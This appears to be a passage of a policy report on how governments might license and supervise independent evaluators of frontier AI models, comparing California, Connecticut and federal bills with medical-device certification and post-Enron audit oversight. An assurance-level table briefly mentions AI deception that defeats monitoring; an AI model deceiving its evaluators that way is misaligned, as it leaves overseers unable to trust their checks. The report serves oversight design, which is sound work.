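| Function | Who performs it under SB 813 |
|---|---|
| Writing technical protocols | Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies to the agency |
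| Setting thresholds: scope | Nobody; the law covers AI systems of any size, and developers decide whether to take part |
| Setting thresholds: admission | Nobody sets a public level; each verifier makes its own judgement |
| Evaluating | Designated verifiers |
| Holding the veto | Nobody |
| Supervising the evaluators | The Government Operations Agency |
| Paying | The developer |

If a designated verifier got Alder to solve 23 problems, it could tell the developer that the model was too dangerous, and the developer could still release it the next day. The public might never find out, because verifiers must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found.

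The law's effect in court is also small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An injured person could also use this rule, for instance by citing audit warnings that the developer ignored. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh such evidence, so the clause may change little.

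California has therefore assigned the job of supervising evaluators, which no American public body does today, but has not required any developer to hire an evaluator. The Assembly committee describes the opposite approach in Illinois, where the legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would make large developers hire an outside auditor every year. That bill relies on generally accepted auditing standards for the quality of the audits.

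### Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme that will run from October 2027 to March 2031. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), it replaces a similar section of another bill. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant must list the harms it will look for, define an acceptable level of each risk, and propose measurements and targets.

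Connecticut thus lets verifiers propose the admission threshold, a decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to make. Suppose the department approves one verifier that fails any model solving at least 20 of the 40 laboratory problems and another that sets the limit at 26. Alder, which solved 23, would fail with the first verifier and pass with the second. Its developer could get a certificate by choosing the second, even if both tested the model perfectly.

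The certificate is worth more than California's audit, but Connecticut attaches sensible conditions to it. A developer can use it as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for risks that the verifier had state approval to assess. It has no effect in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly or misled the verifier. It also loses the benefit if it failed to make a correction that the verifier required, which gives it a reason to fix problems the verifier finds.

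The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the department should know how many developers joined and what verification cost them, but it will probably know little about whether verification prevents serious accidents. The act does not settle who pays the verifiers.

Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July text would require two kinds of outside review (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether those frameworks, and the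 safeguards behind them, were good enough. A developer would count as very large if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

This bill does contain a public standard. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. But verifiers could apply that test very differently. Take a model with expected benefits of $20 billion that might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. One verifier looks at the test results and puts the chance of disaster at 1%, and another looks at the same results and puts it at 3%. The expected losses are

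0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion and 0.03 × $1 trillion = $30 billion,

so the model passes with the first verifier and fails with the second. Nobody can yet estimate such chances precisely enough to show that either verifier is wrong.

The July text also lets the Commerce Department raise the scope threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though the threshold should fall as AI training becomes more efficient.

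| | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Each verifier proposes its methods; the agency sets criteria for verifiers | Each verifier proposes acceptable risk levels and tests; the department approves them | Congress sets the general test; each verifier proposes how to apply it |
| Who licenses verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | An under secretary in the Commerce Department |
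| Who chooses and pays | The developer, if it wants a verifier | The developer chooses; the act has no rule on payment | The developer, which must hire one if it is very large |
| What verification earns in court | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Evidence in some private lawsuits | The licensing rules give it no special status |
| Who can withdraw the licence | The agency, under procedures due by 2028 | The department's commissioner | The under secretary, who must do so on certain findings |

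BillTrack50 notes that the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency and would override some state laws on AI auditing. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would therefore have no common public standard to assess against, and the definition of acceptable risk could vary between them, as it can in Connecticut.

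### Europe's medical-device certifiers

Europe has relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. A manufacturer that wants to sell an implant in the EU hires a "notified body", an organisation authorised by a national government to certify devices. The manufacturer can choose one from any member state, and pays it. Because the implant cannot be sold without a certificate, a notified body can block its sale, a power that neither California nor Connecticut gives its verifiers.

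The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

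Courts then disagreed about what the certifier owed the women. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the rules on compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim a few months later. In another case in 2020, the same German court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients.

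In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. The country's highest court sent the case back in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, an appeal court in Paris found that the certifier had been negligent.

PIP deceived its certifier, and a government-paid inspector who gave the same notice might have missed the fraud too. The case is therefore better evidence against predictable inspections than against payment by the manufacturer. A 2012 investigation by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* provides more direct evidence of leniency. Undercover reporters posing as the makers of a hip implant with known design faults found certifiers that seemed willing to approve it.

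The EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017, which took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but under much closer supervision:

- Experts from the European Commission and other member states help assess a certifier before its own government authorises it.
- Certifiers must audit manufacturers at least once a year. At least once every five years they must arrive unannounced and test samples.
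- As a rule, the same lead auditor cannot audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- A manufacturer cannot apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. If it changes certifier, it must disclose earlier refusals and any applications it withdrew before a decision.
- Independent experts review certifiers' work on some of the riskiest implants.

AI laws could easily copy the rule on disclosing refusals. An evaluator that knew what previous evaluators had decided would examine the model more closely, and a regulator could ask why the developer had kept looking for another evaluator. SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot have no such rule.

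The joint assessments also address shopping for lenient governments. A certificate from any EU country is valid in all of them, so one lenient government could let weak certifiers serve the whole EU. American states could recreate this problem if they accept each other's verifiers. Connecticut's evaluation must recommend legislation on reciprocity with other states where that would be useful, and Virginia and Ohio are also considering licensed verifiers.

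Stricter supervision also made certifiers scarce. The EU had about 80 medical device certifiers in the early 2010s, but only around 20 were authorised under the new regulation when it took effect. The number authorised has since risen to about 50. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because it feared hospitals would lose products they needed. AI would start with far fewer qualified verifiers than Europe had for medical devices.

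### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in its 2025 analysis that certifiers would lower their standards to win clients. AI Frontiers makes the same objection to the licensing model in general, and the evidence from Gujarat and credit ratings suggests the danger is real.

Supporters rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence, which the FRONTIER Act's July text makes unusually strong. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified lack adequate safeguards. This does not apply if the verifier reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and the failure was entirely due to the developer not acting on that advice. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to document the problems they find.

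But an official can use that power only after discovering that the safeguards were inadequate, which takes much of the expertise that government supposedly lacks. The official may also hesitate if there are few verifiers. If three verifiers each do 10 evaluations a year, removing one leaves the other two with 15 each. Developers waiting to release models would press the government to let the third continue.

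Under Ball's proposal, developers would lose their legal protection if the verifier that certified them lost its licence. This should make careful developers avoid verifiers with bad records. It would also make the government more reluctant to revoke a licence, because revoking one could expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

Hadfield and Clark rely on measurable outcomes, which could work well for common harms. Suppose self-driving cars overseen by one private regulator crash once per million miles, while those overseen by a more lenient regulator crash twice. After 50 million miles each, the two groups would have had about 50 and 100 crashes, and the government could see the difference.

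Catastrophes are too rare for governments to judge verifiers by how many occur. If each model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a verifier that approved 50 models would have a 95% chance that none of them caused one. A lenient verifier that approved models twice as dangerous would still have a 90% chance. Governments could instead measure something more frequent, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, but officials would then have to choose the tests and thresholds themselves, and supporters of licensed private verifiers want specialists to do much of that work.

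Liability rules can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to make its model safer. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages, an expected cost of $20 million. A complete defence like the one in the first version of SB 813 would be worth up to $20 million a year, whether or not certification had made the model safer. A presumption of due care that let the developer avoid half of those payments would be worth $10 million. The more liability a certificate removes, the more a developer gains by finding a verifier that will grant it.

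Dropping the shield from SB 813 removed that temptation, but it also removed the main reason for a developer to join. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the trade group TechNet complained in January 2026 that the scheme lacked clear incentives. Connecticut's limited protection is a reasonable compromise, although it may be too small to attract a developer that expects a bad result. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for very large developers, so they would have to participate even without a shield.

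Making verifiers themselves liable would encourage care more directly, but the PIP case shows that liability can be uncertain and slow. The threat would probably work best against plain negligence, such as ignoring a warning or never asking for a record that any competent inspector would check.

None of these answers requires developers to choose their own verifiers. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, suggests exploring licences for evaluators, as well as government or pooled funding that would keep them financially independent of any one developer. A levy could pay licensed verifiers, and a neutral body could assign them, giving more work to those whose findings held up best when a second team repeated their tests. Verifiers would still compete to develop better methods, as Hadfield and Clark want, but would no longer need to please the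 developers they assess.

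## Supervising the evaluators and keeping the roles apart over time

Even if a law assigns AI evaluators neutrally, guarantees their pay and gives them a right of access, oversight could be weak ten years later without anyone breaking the law. Developers might hire away the best testers. Seats meant for the public might go to people who used to work in the industry, because they know the subject. Evaluators might stop asking for documents that developers are slow to hand over, and legislators might trim the budget.

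A budget cut alone can seriously weaken the supervision of evaluators. In the levy example, evaluators carried out 25 evaluations a year, and a second team repeated five of them, chosen at random. An evaluator responsible for five of the 25 had a 71% chance of having at least one repeated. If a budget cut reduced the repeats to two a year, that chance would fall to 37%.

### Auditing before and after Enron

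Listed companies in the United States must pay an outside firm to audit their accounts. Until 2002 the large audit firms mostly supervised one another. Every three years, one firm reviewed another's work, and a small board funded by the profession oversaw the reviews. In 2000 the board wanted to check whether firms were following the independence rules, but the accountants' professional institute refused to pay for the check.

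The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits in accounts that the audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, and a strict audit could have cost it both fees. Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen at about the time Enron collapsed.

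The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also made lead partners hand over each client after five years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but independent directors now do the hiring.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget. Only two members can be accountants, and an accountant can chair the board only after at least five years out of practice. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection.

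Listed companies and brokers pay most of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's costs through a compulsory fee like FASB's, but the fee doesn't protect the board from the SEC. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the SEC remove board members only for good cause. The SEC has replaced most of the board after each of the last three changes of president.

### Better audits or gentler inspectors?

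PCAOB inspectors call an audit deficient when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
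|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's latest drop at 1 in 14,000. The drop could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors picked, since they choose most of them by risk.

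Kramer suggests that the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits that this explanation is speculative. Audit firms can challenge a draft report in private. Since 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The board's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, whose rate fell the most of the Big Four. Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about EY's report.

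There is also a reasonable case that the improvement is real. EY attributes it to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates were already falling under the old board, and the Big Four's combined rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors have not become lenient with everyone either, since they found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

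Other changes at the PCAOB mostly point towards lighter supervision. It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, down from about $400 million in 2025 (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August it planned to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. However, the PCAOB's chair wants a permanent inspection programme for brokers' auditors by early 2027.

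Outsiders can't yet tell whether audits have improved or inspectors have become more lenient. But they can debate it, because the law requires the PCAOB to publish inspection results for each firm. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI evaluators.

### The KPMG leak

An audit firm can also improve its inspection results by finding out what the inspectors will look at. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013, and KPMG then recruited from the PCAOB. SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that a PCAOB supervisor downloaded confidential inspection material before leaving for KPMG, then obtained more from an inspector who later joined KPMG too. It also alleges that a third PCAOB employee leaked inspection plans while looking for a job at KPMG, and that senior people at the firm used the information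 to go over the papers for at least seven bank audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 and admitted the facts in the SEC's order, including that its staff had revised audit papers after issuing the audit reports. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), some auditors had also cheated on training exams by changing a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and some passed with less than 25% of their answers correct. In 2022, the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022).

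KPMG said it learned of the leak in 2017 from someone inside the firm. The inspections had not exposed the scheme. A required gap between jobs might have stopped the first two people from moving to KPMG so quickly, but the third leaked information while still working for the PCAOB. A supervisor of AI evaluators would therefore also need its staff to report any job talks with an evaluator or developer, and to stop working on that organisation at once. It should share its list of backchecks with only a few people, and collect the first evaluator's records before announcing a backcheck so that nobody can alter them.

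### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to undergo audits by experts with access to confidential information. They define four levels of audit, based on how much the auditor can see and how much it must take on trust. Their cost figures are loose estimates. Some of the paper's nearly 50 authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that could gain from more auditing.

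| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one model, plus some internal information | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to models' inner workings, internal documents and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
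| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise visits to buildings | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The outside evaluator that spent three weeks on Alder was working at about level 1. It could discover that the model solved 23 problems, but not that the developer was using a more dangerous version internally. The levy example allowed $800,000 for each evaluation, which is between the estimated costs of levels 1 and 2.

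Stating the level would make it easier to see when audits become less thorough. If a report says only that a model passed an independent audit, a developer can cut the auditor's access from six months to three weeks without the public noticing. Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly.

### Limits on fees, shares and job moves

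Under the proposed rules, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company. Other team members could own shares but would have to disclose them, because many experts hold such shares and a complete ban might leave too few auditors. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting. At level 3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but they suspect AI may need a higher limit because there are so few developers. If there were five developers, an evaluator could earn at most 75% of its income from them under a 15% limit, or 50% under a 10% limit. It would have to earn the rest from other work, perhaps by testing smaller companies' models.

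A limit like this can miss a team's dependence on one client. Enron's $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's roughly $9 billion worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge. A supervisor should therefore measure dependence for each team as well as for the whole firm.

Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, but do not say how long it should last. Financial auditing offers some possible lengths. In the US, a firm generally cannot audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. EU law makes the lead auditor of a listed company wait two years before taking a senior management job there. Long waits could discourage people from becoming evaluators, so Brundage and colleagues would let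 recent developer employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

They did not choose a way to pay auditors but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. There has been little progress. California's SB 813, signed in September, lets developers keep paying their own verifiers.

### A body to audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and could take away an auditor's accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with developers for staff. It could check an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access.

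Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove them. Sharing that power would address the PCAOB's main weakness, that one agency controls who sits on its board. But American officials may not want foreign governments to help choose people with access to American developers' secrets. A more modest safeguard would be fixed, staggered terms and a published reason for every removal, although *Trump v. Slaughter* may limit how far Congress can protect members of a body with government powers.

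Such a body could take years to create. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of audits, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Donors would be the safest source of funding, since developers who contributed would be paying for reports on their own auditors.

### Audits that miss the point

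Honest auditors with a good supervisor can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center has some stake in this, since Nguyen and colleagues suggested it as a coordinator of evaluators.

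Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. The centre says the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It applies only to tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one violation at the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

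The centre's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they're meant to. A supervisor that checks only whether evaluators followed the protocol would not notice if the protocol no longer measured anything useful. The supervisor should be able to send a bad protocol back to the people who wrote it.

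### Five checks for decay

A supervisor could publish five figures every year for each evaluator or developer. A bad figure is a reason to investigate but does not prove misconduct.

| Check | Bad reading | What else could explain it | Where the cut-off comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an evaluator's income from one developer, counting free computing | Above 15%, or rising every year | There are few developers, or one large investigation fell in that year | Financial auditing uses 10% or 15% |
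| Staff who move between an evaluator and a developer it tests within two years | More than one tester in ten each year | Developers are the main employers in a small field | Two years comes from EU audit law; one in ten is an illustration |
| Share of reports published without developers' edits | Below half, or falling steadily | Deeper access puts more secrets and dangerous details into reports | Illustration |
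| Backchecks that reach a different decision from the first evaluation | More than one in five | The second team had better tools or more time | Illustration |
| Requests for access that a developer refuses | More than one in ten, or any refusal without a good reason | The evaluator has weak security, or asked for more than it needed | One in ten is an illustration; Brundage and colleagues would count an unjustified refusal against the developer |

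When staff leave for developers, the supervisor should look at what they worked on just before they left. An evaluator with 20 testers reaches the limit when two leave for developers, which could easily happen in an ordinary year. A departure is more worrying if the person had just led a favourable evaluation of the new employer. Backchecking that person's last few evaluations would help show whether they were sound.

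The figure for unedited reports should be a share of all evaluations, including any that never led to a report. Otherwise a developer could improve the figure by ending an awkward evaluation early. The supervisor should also see the full text of each report and record why the developer wanted each cut. A low figure may be harmless if most cuts are about how to make a weapon, but it is a bad sign if most are about the developer's mistakes.

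Backchecks exposed false pollution reports in Gujarat, but a supervisor of AI evaluators would have far fewer of them to learn from. Suppose backchecks disagree with honest teams' results 10% of the time, and the supervisor makes five a year and raises an alarm if more than one in five disagree. The supervisor would raise a false alarm in about 8% of years, or once every 12 years. If the true disagreement rate rose to 30%, the supervisor would still miss it in just over half of all years. The supervisor should therefore add up results over several years.

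It should also record which team was more lenient. If both teams are equally strict, the first team should be the more lenient one in about half of their disagreements. It would be more lenient in six disagreements in a row by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This comparison is fair only if both teams have similar time and tools. If the teams never disagree, that can also be a warning sign, because the first team may have known which work the second would repeat.

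Refusals are easy to undercount because an evaluator that expects a refusal may stop asking, and a developer can delay its answer until the evaluation is over. The supervisor should compare each evaluator's requests with a standard list of what it ought to see, and count long delays as refusals. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. A public record of requests and answers would give outsiders some evidence about this.

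Evaluators and developers will try to improve these figures once they matter, as KPMG did with its inspection results. The supervisor should take them from contracts, payrolls and access logs where it can, rather than from organisations' own reports. It should publish similar figures about itself, including its budget, the number of backchecks and its board members' past employers, and have an outsider check them.
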